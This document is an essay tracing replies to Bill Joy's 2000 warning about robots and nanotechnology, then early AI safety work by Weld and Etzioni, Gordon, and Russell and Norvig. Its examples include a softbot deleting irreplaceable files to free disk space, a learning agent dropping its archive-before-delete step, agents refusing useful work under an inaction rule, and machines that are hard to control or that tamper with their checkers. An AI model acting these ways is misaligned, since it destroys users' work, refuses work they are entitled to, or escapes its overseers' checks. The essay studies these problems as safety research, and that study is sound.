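Joy forecast that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would soon endanger human survival, and he proposed relinquishment as the remedy. A critic could reject either the forecast or the proposal while accepting the other. Someone who thinks intelligent robots are centuries away may still want strict limits on engineered germs. Moravec expected such robots fairly soon but rejected relinquishment.

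Several senior people in computing replied to Joy in 2000. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wrote a response with Paul Duguid, who worked in social and cultural studies in education at Berkeley. Karin, the supercomputing director, answered in July. In September Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and one of Joy's critics, published a long essay on the website Edge that discussed Joy by name. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, then attacked Lanier's essay.

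### Would software keep up with hardware?

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted the hardware forecast behind Joy's warning, that computers would become a million times faster within about 30 years. But he saw no sign that software would improve to match. Chislenko, Davies and Holland had raised the same doubt, and Lanier tried to explain why software was so hard to improve.

Lanier's main explanation was "brittleness". A single wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a slightly weak bolt rarely brings down a bridge. Programmers therefore keep old code that works and make new code fit it. Faster processors also keep creating demand for new versions, so programmers hurry and take shortcuts that make the next programmer's job harder. Joy had made his reputation by improving the Unix operating system. Lanier had hated Unix in the 1970s, and he was dismayed that the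 industry's great hope in 2000 was Linux, which he considered the same thing under a new name.

Lanier also argued that problems grow along with the computers that solve them. Ten years earlier, his laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was much faster but took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections. He added that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work.

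Ten years of Moore's law would make computers a hundred times faster. The table shows how much larger a problem a computer could then solve in the same time.

| How the work grows with the size of the problem | Largest problem after ten years |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | 100 times larger |
| With the square of the size | 10 times larger |
| With the cube of the size | About 4.6 times larger |
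| Doubles with each added item | Six or seven items larger |

Faster hardware hardly helps with problems of the last kind. But building a mind may not be one of them, and brains don't get bigger every year as disks do. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. There must therefore be a method of thinking that runs quickly on slow parts if many of them work at once. Lanier's arithmetic doesn't rule out such a method, though the brain's example doesn't show that people can discover it.

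### Kurzweil's answer on software

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a tendency to be so absorbed in present difficulties that one misses the long-term trend. His example was the human genome. In the mid-1980s biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted a plan to finish in 15 years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace, but only about 14 if the yearly output doubled every year.

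Genome sequencing is a good example of how exponential progress can surprise specialists, but it differs from building intelligence because biochemists knew what they had to sequence, had a method that worked and could count how much remained. Nobody could say what fraction of the software for a mind programmers had already written.

Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processors' price-performance doubled about every year. Over 30 years, programmers would become 32 times as productive, and processors would deliver about a billion times as much performance per dollar. Kurzweil offered his estimate as evidence that software was improving exponentially, but the gap between the two figures supports much of Lanier's complaint. Also, productivity measures how quickly people write the kinds of program they already understand.

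His example of speech recognition was much stronger. In 1985 a package with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, needed three hours of training and couldn't handle continuous speech. By 2001 a $50 package recognized 100,000 words of continuous speech after five minutes of training. The price per word of vocabulary fell by a factor of 10,000 in 16 years, halving about every 14 months. Programmers who became twice as productive every six years could not have achieved this alone. Faster processors, a mass market and better methods probably accounted for most of the decline.

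Lanier had also mentioned speech recognition and translation as exceptions to his complaint. In hindsight, the two men had found the most important exception. Speech recognition programs improved largely by learning from recordings and text, so nobody had to write down every rule.

Kurzweil answered the charge that complex software is always fragile by citing the programs that land airplanes and monitor patients in intensive care. These show that a complex program can be reliable. But Lanier had said that people could approximate reliability at great expense, and landing software is a narrow product that undergoes expensive testing.

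### Copying the methods of the brain

Kurzweil complained that Lanier had ignored his plan for developing the software of intelligence, which was to work out how the brain produces intelligence. The brain has several hundred regions with different kinds of neurons and connections. He wanted researchers to scan each region, model how it processes information, and reproduce its function in a program, without necessarily simulating every neuron. He expected detailed models of all the regions within thirty years.

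He offered one working example, by Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and combined them in software. Used as the first stage of a speech recognizer, the model could pick out one speaker against background sounds. But hearing begins with a physical signal that researchers can control and measure. The regions a person uses to plan a holiday or judge a friend's honesty would be much harder to test one by one.

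*Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a critique of Joy, distinguished science from engineering. Understanding intelligence would take new science, so nobody could predict when it would happen, but copying a person atom by atom would be an engineering problem. Kurzweil's plan fell between the two, because he didn't need to copy every atom but did need to understand enough to know which details he could leave out.

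Kurzweil thought the task was manageable because the brain grows from a small set of instructions. He put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, although the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Growth is partly random, and experience then adjusts the connections. Engineers therefore don't have to specify a mind one connection at a time, but the instructions may still be hard to find or understand, since a compressed file is shorter than the original and much harder to read.

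Kurzweil also corrected the dates that Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain's hardware by 2020. He expected the software to take until about 2030, which was also Joy's date for the intelligent robot, and machine intelligence to dominate biological intelligence perhaps by 2040 or 2050.

Neither man anticipated later AI very well. The large language models of the 2020s are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, and they can converse, translate and write working programs. Lanier had doubted that Moore's law would let a neural network grow "huge and fast enough" to reach an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Networks did grow enormously and acquire abilities that nobody had programmed. But he had also said that faster hardware would not be enough without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and researchers did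 have to invent better network designs and training methods.

Kurzweil was right that learning could produce complex behavior without equally complex hand-written rules. But engineers built language models without first having detailed models of the brain's regions. Ordinary software remains full of bugs and old code, much as Lanier expected.

### Are bad programs a form of protection?

Lanier argued that the faults of computers were people's best insurance for long-term survival. Cave's newspaper profile, *Artificial Stupidity*, simplified this in its subtitle to the claim that computers are too dumb to take over the world, but Lanier's argument also covered biology and nanotechnology. He thought that redesigning living things or matter would require very good software, so bad software would keep the most frightening projects slow and expensive.

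He described three likely futures for "super-nanobots". They might run old software, evolve no faster than living things, or do new things soon but depend on people. He wrote that humans would be in control in all three.

The first two of these futures aren't as safe as he supposed. In 2001, Brown and Duguid mentioned the "I love you" virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila and crippled machines around the world. The virus needed no intelligence, and it could run on many machines that used the ordinary software of the time. Brittle programs can be easier to attack because they have more faults to exploit.

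Evolution at a natural pace can also be fast enough to hurt people. Lanier argued that things able to change quickly can't change very much. He pointed out that germs quickly adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to turn into owls. But a germ can cause an epidemic without changing that much, and Joy's designed plague required only a more dangerous germ.

Lanier's argument has some force for projects that need precision. A company that wants to alter a human gene has to rule out harmful side effects, and someone who wants a plague to strike only one group of people would face similar difficulties. A person willing to kill indiscriminately can tolerate many more mistakes, so bad software gives more protection against elaborate weapons than against crude ones.

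George Dyson, a historian of technology, thought unreliable code might have the opposite effect from the one Lanier expected. He recalled John von Neumann's work on making reliable organisms out of unreliable components. In a reply that McCarty (2000) quotes in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, Dyson argued that bad code was pushing computing toward the fault tolerance of living things. If he was right, brittleness would be a temporary protection at best. He drew an analogy with molecular biology but gave no example of a program that had become more lifelike because of its bugs.

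### Lanier and Brooks on whether AI is a mistake

Lanier objected to AI itself as well as to the forecasts. He wrote that the field rested on an intellectual mistake, which he traced to Alan Turing. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed treating the machine as intelligent if the judge can't. Lanier pointed out that the machine might also pass because the person had become less intelligent.

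Lanier thought this was already happening. Americans borrowed money they didn't need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded it. Microsoft Word users put up with a program that guessed, often wrongly, what they wanted to type. He thought people who expected computers to become intelligent were more willing to excuse such programs. He concluded that there was "no epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software.

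Brooks (2002) answered him in *Flesh and Machines*. By then Brooks directed a laboratory of 230 people and chaired the robotics company iRobot (Salon, 2002). He had known Moravec since Moravec lived in his Stanford laboratory (Kurzweil, 2002, *Review of Flesh and Machines*). Brooks was willing to believe that people made themselves stupid to suit bad software, but he pointed out that this doesn't show that Turing's test is invalid, and that even a bad test would not make intelligent machines impossible.

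Brooks was right about the logic. Even if a school's exam is easy to cheat on, some students may still know the subject. But he answered only one version of the argument. Lanier had written that a "more sophisticated reading" would treat the argument as a practical reason to avoid believing in AI, because believers tolerate bad programs. That claim is about behavior, and somebody could test it by comparing how readily believers and skeptics tolerate such programs. Lanier supported it with anecdotes, which Brooks didn't dispute.

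Brooks suspected that Lanier was afraid to give up the idea that humans are special. He had already called Lanier "a closet Searlean" in a comment on Edge dated 25 September 2000, which Kurzweil quotes. He meant that Lanier, like Searle, had assumed from the start that a computer can't have a mind.

Brooks supported this diagnosis with the history of chess. By his account, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that no program would ever beat him, and lost to one in 1967. Dreyfus then said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player, and later that none would beat the world champion. Critics of AI had repeatedly set such limits and then had to withdraw them. This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that a computer will never do some particular thing, but it is little help in predicting when a computer will do it, since the chess predictions took three decades to fail.

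Brooks's positive argument was that people are machines. A body consists of molecules that interact according to physical laws, and people have intelligence and emotions, so being a machine can't by itself prevent something from having them. Engineers could in principle build a copy of a person, then gradually change it to silicon and steel. If Brooks's premises are correct, the argument shows that machine minds are possible, but not how long they will take to build.

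Brooks made modest claims about the robots of the time. Kismet, a robot in his laboratory, had a "loneliness" drive that only certain experiences, such as seeing a human face, could satisfy. When the drive was strong, the robot's visual system rated skin-colored objects above colorful toys. Visitors sometimes responded as though Kismet had feelings, but Brooks wrote that most people would say it had none. He also thought most people would agree that computers lacked deep insight and couldn't reason across very different subjects.

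Joy could have accepted nearly all of this, because he already believed that intelligent machines were possible and feared them for that reason. Brooks's account of wounded human pride may explain why some people deny that machines can think, but it doesn't address Joy's concern about what such machines would do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that Lanier's essay seemed to complain both that believers in superhuman machines were hopelessly wrong and that people should not follow them because they might succeed. In the passage McCarty quotes, Dennett suggested combining the two complaints to mean that the believers were wrong, but that people might create something else that was evil by taking the believers seriously. Lanier's credit-rating example fits this reading well.

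### Could robots learn?

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) called worries about robots premature. They wrote that an "inability to learn in any significant way" severely limited whatever intelligence robots seemed to have, and that without learning, robots would lack common sense for a long time. They said Toyota had invested heavily in robots but was considering replacing them with people on many production lines. In their view, computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old.

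Brown and Duguid treated learning as something machines lacked. This was mostly fair as a description of the robots in factories and laboratories, but it was too strong as a statement about computer science, even in 2000. Researchers had already made learning work on a small scale, and Bell Laboratories' digit reader, for instance, was in commercial use. Such programs learned one narrow task from many examples, which is still far from what a child does.

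Later systems overturned this objection more thoroughly than any of the others. AlphaGo learned to play Go, and language models then learned to converse about almost any subject. In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) described natural language processing as forever just around the next corner, but it arrived about two decades later.

Brown and Duguid had a deeper reason for their doubts, which has held up better. They thought robots were handicapped most by having no social life, because people learn to speak, think and use common sense by living with others. They joked that robots would not threaten society until they could sing in a choir, survive a committee meeting or engineer a cartel. They were probably right about where common sense comes from, but they didn't foresee that language models could learn so much of it without joining a community, from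 an enormous record of people explaining, arguing and joking with one another.

They preferred to think of programs as complements to people. An Internet "bot" could search quickly but was often inept at tasks that called for judgment or discretion, so a bot and a person made a good team. This view is close to Vinge's hope for intelligence amplification (IA). The argument depends on machines remaining bad at what people do well, so it becomes less reassuring as machines learn.

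### One, two, three, a million

Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to make the mistake of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every later step as trivial once somebody has taken the first. They found three such leaps in Joy's article: from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species.

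Brown and Duguid had worked at PARC with Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler, who built software there for designing molecular machines and simulated the results. Brown and Duguid thought the simulations showed that such machines were feasible in theory. But nobody had described in any detail how to get from a simulation to a working system, and they expected useful machines to be decades away.

Their objection is sound. If a hypothetical disaster requires five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening by 2030, the chance that all five will happen is only about 33 percent. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the combined chance falls to about 3 percent. Real steps may not be independent, since one breakthrough can make the next more likely, but a forecaster who ignores the separate steps will usually be overconfident.

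A lower probability weakens Joy's dates more than his case for caution, since few people would ignore a 3 percent chance of extinction. The objection also does not apply equally to his three technologies. Germs already copy themselves and spread between people, so a plague requires fewer new inventions than a robot species does.

The longer reply illustrated the same mistake with nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light ordinary houses, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. He admitted that nobody had worked these things out but thought that "the difficulties are difficulties of detail". Brown and Duguid report that in 1974 experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. The actual number was around 100.

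They added that people rarely predict truly explosive growth, citing the spread of the World Wide Web after the release of the Mosaic browser. This is true, but it doesn't make the future any safer. If forecasters miss explosive growth as often as they predict it wrongly, a technology that looks distant may still arrive suddenly.

### Could society apply the brakes?

Brown and Duguid focused less on robots than on what they called tunnel vision. They argued that Joy saw no controls on the technology rushing toward society because he looked at the technology alone. Governments, courts, markets, professional networks and protest movements all shape what people build. Environmentalists, worried neighbors, regulators and treaties had together slowed the progress of nuclear power "to a crawl".

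The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. A power station is large, expensive and easy to find, and its owner needs permission to build it. Joy argued in his fifth step that the new technologies would need only knowledge, not large facilities or permission. Much of the opposition to nuclear power also grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A society can learn from an accident that stays near one site, but an organism that copies itself may not leave enough time to learn. While protest and regulation were slowing the construction of power stations, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

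Brown and Duguid took a more recent example from genetic engineering. In about a year, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, Cargill had met protests in poor countries over its patents, and consumers had begun to boycott modified foods. The longer reply adds the case of StarLink, a modified corn that got into other crops. They wrote that Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing the corn and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination.

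These cases show that the public can quickly change a company's plans, because a company needs customers. The public has no such power over a terrorist. Public pressure also slowed even commercial products without stopping them. Brown and Duguid cited a supporter of genetically modified food who had declared the business dead, but farmers later planted such crops on a much larger area than in 2000.

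Joy had taken some account of complexity in his Wired article (2000). He described how antibiotics had produced resistant bacteria and DDT had produced resistant mosquitoes, and concluded that changes to a system with many interacting parts are hard to predict, especially when human actions are involved. Brown and Duguid agreed that people and technology affect each other unpredictably, but they expected society's reactions to restrain a danger, while Joy expected the unpredictable effects to make things worse. Both sides' examples are real, so neither can settle the question by pointing to complexity alone.

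In their second reply, Brown and Duguid argued that any new form of life that copies itself must depend on a material environment, and that society could look there for ways to limit it. This is a good answer to Joy's warning about robots, which could not reproduce without factories. It resembles Merkle's idea of machines that can't copy themselves without an outside signal. It is a much weaker answer to the threat of a plague, because a human disease depends on people as its environment.

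The first reply gave two examples of society dealing successfully with danger: preventing the expected computer failures of the year 2000 and responding to unexpected events such as epidemics. The year 2000 problem had a known cause and a fixed deadline, and hardly anybody wanted the computers to fail. Epidemics are closer to what Joy feared. When COVID-19 appeared, researchers produced vaccines within about a year, but the disease still killed millions of people.

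Brown and Duguid ended by comparing Joy to Thomas Malthus, who had predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who thought that technology would crush society. They called such warnings "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because an alarmed society acts to prevent what it has been warned about. They were grateful to Joy for warning of possible trouble ahead. But their argument works only if people take the warning seriously, and readers who concluded that society always saves itself would have less reason to act.

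### What should the people who build technology do?

Brown and Duguid's examples support part of Joy's proposal. When Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, it relinquished that work, at least for a while. Brown and Duguid criticized Joy's choice of who should restrain technology. In the longer reply, they wrote that conscientious scientists' refusal to work on dangerous technologies seemed weak compared with the threat. They looked to society as a whole and suggested that transformative technologies might require new institutions.

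Joy was closer to Brown and Duguid on relinquishment than the titles of their articles suggest. Brown and Duguid were right that individual refusal is weak. An employer can usually replace an engineer who declines a job, and the people most likely to refuse are those who would have been most careful. But Joy also wanted inspectors with powers like those proposed for biological weapons, and that would have required the kind of institution Brown and Duguid had in mind.

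Lanier worried that Joy's warning would encourage people to treat technology as though it acted on its own. He called this "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people would stop taking responsibility for what they built. Whatever happened, he wrote, would be the work of individuals who did specific things. This is a fair objection to forecasts that present superhuman machines as inevitable, as Vinge's nearly does. It applies less well to Joy, who told engineers that they were responsible and asked them to stop. Even if people are fully responsible for releasing a technology, they may be unable to call it back.

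Lanier's own fear was inequality. If software stayed bad, treatments that greatly extended life would be possible but very expensive, and the richest people might become almost a separate species. Kurzweil replied that such technologies would quickly become almost free, as information on the Web had. Each conclusion depends on its author's view of software. If skilled people must design and check a treatment for every patient, its price won't fall as a microprocessor's does, but it might if a reliable program can do the design.

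Kurzweil made fun of Joy again in the same essay, saying it was sometimes unclear whether Joy's manifesto had another half, on the benefits of technology. Joy had acknowledged those benefits, and Kurzweil accepted that nanotechnology and human-level AI would bring "profound new problems and dangers". The two men agreed on much of the forecast. Kurzweil thought progress was good on balance, and he had already proposed narrower limits than Joy's.

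Karin, a senior figure in supercomputing, replied that he disagreed with most of Joy's analyses and with many of the pundits Joy relied on. He did not believe that technologists were inevitably creating monsters. But he gave no technical reason for doubting the forecast about robots, so readers have only his opinion to go on.

Karin asked why Joy should single out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics when ordinary computing already raised hard moral questions. Veterinarians were implanting identification chips in pets, and ecologists were tracking wild animals by satellite. Karin wondered whether parents should put such chips in small children, and whether it was acceptable to be able to locate everyone all the time. He also wanted people to keep worrying about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

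Joy chose his three technologies because they could replicate themselves. A tracking chip can badly harm privacy, but it doesn't copy itself, and a government can later ban it. Karin mentioned self-replication only to say that Joy considered it important. Even so, Karin's questions remain relevant, since phones now let companies and governments track billions of people who never agreed to an implant.

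Karin worried about the harm relinquishment could do by denying people useful technology. He suggested that people might need to reconsider nuclear power because of the world's energy problems, whereas Brown and Duguid had cited the slowing of nuclear power as evidence that society could control a dangerous technology.

Karin nevertheless thought that Joy had begun an "invaluable discussion". He argued that scientists and engineers had a professional duty to consider the social effects of their work, and that they would deserve what they got if they left the subject to politicians, ethicists and patent attorneys. He asked his colleagues to join the debate and explain the benefits of their work as well as its dangers, but he didn't ask them to research how to make machines safer.

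## Which AI researchers worked on preventing harm from machines?

Some academic AI researchers did work on preventing harm from machines, though it is less clear how much that work had to do with the machines Vinge and Joy feared. In 1994, a year after Vinge's NASA talk, Weld and Etzioni of the University of Washington presented *The First Law of Robotics* at AAAI's annual conference, one of the field's two main conferences. In what they called "a call to arms," they asked how to stop robots and programs from harming people while obeying them. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had some credible means of making them safe.

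The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. Clarke (1993) had already discussed the implications of Asimov's laws for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*.

Weld and Etzioni began with two everyday accidents. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a "softbot", a robot made only of software, is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Both machines work properly and follow their orders, but the orders leave out something that a human assistant would have understood.

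### How a planner chooses its actions

The softbot in this example uses a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. A programmer gives the planner a description of the world and a list of possible actions, including the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. The user supplies a goal.

The planner takes a part of the goal that isn't yet true and looks for an action that would make it true. If that action has unmet conditions, they become new subgoals. To print a compressed file, for example, the planner chooses the print command, finds that the file must first be readable, and adds an earlier command to uncompress it. It also checks whether any action would undo something that another action needs. The planner stops when it has met every condition.

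An ordinary planner ignores side effects that don't interfere with its goal. If the goal is to free disk space, deleting the only copy of a thesis is as good as deleting any other file of the same size.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world from better to worse. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They cited Stuart Russell's work among the attempts to make this approach practical. Requiring the agent to prove that each action was harmless also took too much computation. They settled for two simpler kinds of constraint, which could express less about harm but fitted easily into existing planners.

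### What "dont-disturb" adds

The stronger constraint, **dont-disturb**, forbids the agent from breaking a given condition at any point. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true before the plan starts is still true after each step.

For the disk-space problem, C states that each item either has a copy on tape or still exists as a file. Suppose the planner considers deleting a document called paper.tex. It compares the effects of the deletion with the constraint and finds that the action is harmful unless the document is already on tape. It then has four possible repairs:

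| Repair | What the planner does | Does it work for paper.tex? |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its harmful effect was already true at the start | No, the file existed at the start |
| Confront | Avoids the circumstances in which the action has the harmful effect | No, deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Adds a step that keeps the constraint true | Yes, it copies the file to tape first |
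| Refuse | Rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal | Yes, if it can free the space some other way |

The plan therefore changes from "delete the file" to "copy the file to tape, then delete it". If the computer has no tape drive and nothing else to delete, the agent must refuse the order. Weld and Etzioni deliberately gave dont-disturb priority over human commands, as Asimov had done with his First Law.

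The agent is responsible only for new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone when the agent starts, a privacy constraint does not require the agent to fix it. This makes any set of dont-disturb constraints compatible, since an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. But the definition does not protect a document that the user saves after the plan begins, because that document did not exist in W₀. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by assuming that only the agent changes the world.

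The check takes little computation. The number of steps grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint, so comparing an action with ten effects against a constraint with five terms takes something like 50 steps. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, because rejecting bad actions early may save time but may also make the planner search much longer for a safe plan, or search forever.

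### Cleaning up with "restore"

Many side effects are acceptable if they are temporary. For these cases, Weld and Etzioni wrote a weaker constraint, **restore**, under which the agent may break a condition while it works but should make it true again by the end. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail to find a message should compress it again afterwards. The order of priority is also reversed, so the user's goal overrides restore when the two conflict.

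The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds cleanup steps. This can fail when two actions would achieve the goal equally well but only one leaves a permanent mess, because the planner may choose the messy one before planning the cleanup. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, and they thought this was because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible. Leaving cleanup until last would be riskier in settings where fewer actions can be reversed.

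### What Weld and Etzioni left unsolved

Weld and Etzioni assumed that their planner had complete and correct information about the starting state, and that each action had exactly the effects its programmer had listed. They considered how to relax these assumptions their most important open question. The pothole robot could not rely on them, since it would need to notice an oil slick that nobody had listed among the effects of its actions, and to allow for cars it didn't control.

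They also had no good way to handle trade-offs. An agent that makes an omelet has to break some eggs, but dont-disturb would either forbid breaking any or allow breaking all of them. They suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but noted that it might have to examine every plan to find the one that used the least.

The second half of Asimov's law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction, was even harder. An agent that followed it might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. It could also start tidying up while a person was still working, because it wouldn't know what that person was trying to do. Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

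They didn't claim their two constraints were the right way to define harm, and the constraints cover only what somebody has thought to write down. A rule that protects files, for example, doesn't prevent harm on a highway. Listing what to protect is manageable for a softbot with a limited set of commands, but gets much harder as a machine gains more ways to affect the world, including ways its designers haven't imagined.

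Weld and Etzioni wrote about the programs of their own time. They said that Asimov's robot brain was not yet within reach, and they used ordinary planning methods instead. Their references include Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" but nothing by Vinge, and Joy's article did not appear until six years later.

Even so, their paper is relevant to Vinge's doubt that built-in rules would survive competition from machines without them. Weld and Etzioni expected the public to reject unsafe agents. They seem right about the softbot, since the rule adds one step and few people would buy a program that destroyed their work to save a step. The customer who chooses the program also suffers the damage. Vinge's argument is stronger when the damage falls on somebody else, or when two countries are racing and each fears losing more than it fears an accident.

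### Why learning can break a guarantee

A planner of this kind keeps obeying its rules because nothing changes the planner. Diana Gordon, of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, worked on agents that change themselves by learning. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, she presented this work as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call.

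Designers can't foresee every situation an agent will meet, so they may want it to adapt. But learning makes its behavior harder to predict. Gordon wanted agents that could check after each adaptation, quickly enough to be useful, whether they still obeyed rules such as "Never delete a user's file".

In her system, an agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Learning can make such a plan unsafe. Suppose a disk-cleaning program has three states: searching, archiving and deleting. Its designers have proved that it never reaches deleting without passing through archiving. The program then learns to go directly from searching to deleting because this frees space faster. It has changed only one transition, but the proof no longer applies.

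Gordon used model checking to test plans. The checker explores every state that a plan can reach and looks for a violation of the rule. If it finds one, it produces a counterexample showing how the violation happens. The method had already found an error that would have caused a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes to make the shaking worse.

An agent at work can't stop for hours to recheck its plan each time it learns something, and the number of states makes rechecking difficult. In Gordon's running example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so together they have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Twenty agents with three states each would have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Engineers had found shortcuts that let them check one system with 10^120 states, but Gordon wrote that nobody had tailored such shortcuts to rechecking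 a plan after learning.

### How Gordon made the checks cheaper

Gordon's best solution was to prove that some kinds of learning can never break certain classes of rule, so an agent that learns only in those ways does not need to be checked against those rules again.

The disk-cleaning example shows why such a proof is possible. If learning only removes transitions, it can't create a new route to the deleting state, so it can't break the rule about archiving first. But it might remove the program's only route to finishing its job. A designer who also required the program to free the space eventually would need a new check, because whether a change is safe depends on the rule as well as the change.

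For kinds of learning that offered no such guarantee, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. In the most favorable result from her tests, one of them was half a billion times faster than standard verification from scratch.

When a plan fails, the counterexample can guide the agent toward a different change or a repair. Gordon left repair methods to future research. Her guarantees also cover only the rules a designer has written, in a model that leaves out most of the world.

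Gordon expected her methods to be useful for planetary rovers, factories and communications networks. She recalled that in New York in 1991, AT&T tried to relieve an electricity shortage by putting its own generators on the local grid. The local power supply became overloaded, AT&T lost its own power, and the failure spread through its network until air travel stopped nationwide. People had chosen that adaptation, but she expected software agents to make more such decisions in future.

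Another of Gordon's examples, closer to Joy's fears, is an antivirus program that evolves better ways to fight viruses but must not evolve to behave like one. Joy had rejected Drexler's nanotechnology shield for much the same reason. Gordon treated the software version of this danger as a partly solvable technical problem.

She wasn't replying to Joy. She had first proposed learning that preserves verified rules in 1998, two years before his article. Her introduction traces the problem to Asimov and to Weld and Etzioni, and mentions neither Vinge nor Joy.

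Gordon's approach would help with a superhuman machine only if designers knew which kinds of change the machine could make and the machine could not tamper with the checker. Designers might not know this about the machine in Good's intelligence explosion, because it designs a successor that may share none of its structure. Vinge had imagined researchers protesting, after it was too late, that they had only adjusted some parameters. Gordon showed that researchers could check some adjustments in advance, but only in systems simple enough to describe completely.

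### "What if we do succeed?"

In 1995, Russell and Norvig raised the larger question in the first edition of their textbook, which ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?"

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traces the question to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*. An aspiring literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they are at a loss. Russell thought someone could ask AI's leaders a similar question. He recalled that the field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI with "little or no consideration" of what would happen if it succeeded. By his account, the 1995 section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

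Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, a talk published by Edge, described his 1994 views in more detail. He thought the benefits could be enormous, but it was already obvious to him that success might cause mass unemployment and that machines smarter than people would be hard to control. He compared people to gorillas wondering whether their ancestors should have produced humans. But he didn't yet understand well why people would fail to control such machines. He was recalling this more than twenty years later, when he was arguing publicly for work on the problem. His account is still fairly credible, because he doesn't claim to have solved the problem early, or even to have thought about it much.

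Weld and Etzioni had published part of an answer in 1994. Their softbot causes harm because it pursues exactly the goal it was given, and a more capable machine with the same incomplete goal could cause much more. Russell was thinking about superhuman machines but had no clear account of this failure, which Weld and Etzioni had illustrated with a less capable program.

### The 2003 edition

In the second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* opens with about 13 pages on whether machines can act intelligently and whether they can really think. The chapter includes Moravec's and Searle's predictions about a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with electronics. Moravec was sure that consciousness would survive, and Searle was equally sure it would vanish.

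Russell and Norvig wrote that most AI researchers didn't care whether a program really thinks, as long as it works. The same attitude makes sense for risk, because a machine that pursues a harmful goal is just as dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Searle's objection to Kurzweil in the hotel bar would therefore have been little comfort to Joy, even if it was correct.

The chapter then discussed whether people should develop AI at all. Russell and Norvig listed six possible problems. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or lose some privacy. The use of AI might also reduce accountability. The sixth problem was that "the success of AI might mean the end of the human race". The standard textbook thus presented extinction to students as a subject for AI researchers to consider, although it listed extinction last.

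Russell and Norvig also wrote that if AI's effects are more likely to be negative than positive, researchers have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. This sounds much like Joy's principle, but the two can give opposite answers, because Joy wanted great caution even if extinction was merely possible. Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of making life much better and a 5 percent chance of killing everybody. A researcher who takes Russell and Norvig's wording literally could continue, since the technology's effects are far more likely to be positive.

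Later editions of the textbook gave the subject more space. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* notes that the extinction risk fills three and a half pages in the third edition (2010), while the other risks get a paragraph or two each. By then the textbook also discussed how hard it is to give a machine the right goal, using the example of a machine that tries to minimize human suffering. Weld and Etzioni's softbot presented the same difficulty, but with only one hard disk at stake.

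### Was this a research agenda?

At least for the programs of the 1990s, this work had clearly stated problems, which are one of the three things a research agenda needs. Weld and Etzioni ended with a list of open questions, and Gordon's long-term goal was to find the fastest way to recheck each combination of learning method and rule. A graduate student could have started on either. Neither paper posed a comparable problem about superhuman machines, and the 1995 textbook had raised the question but not made it a technical problem.

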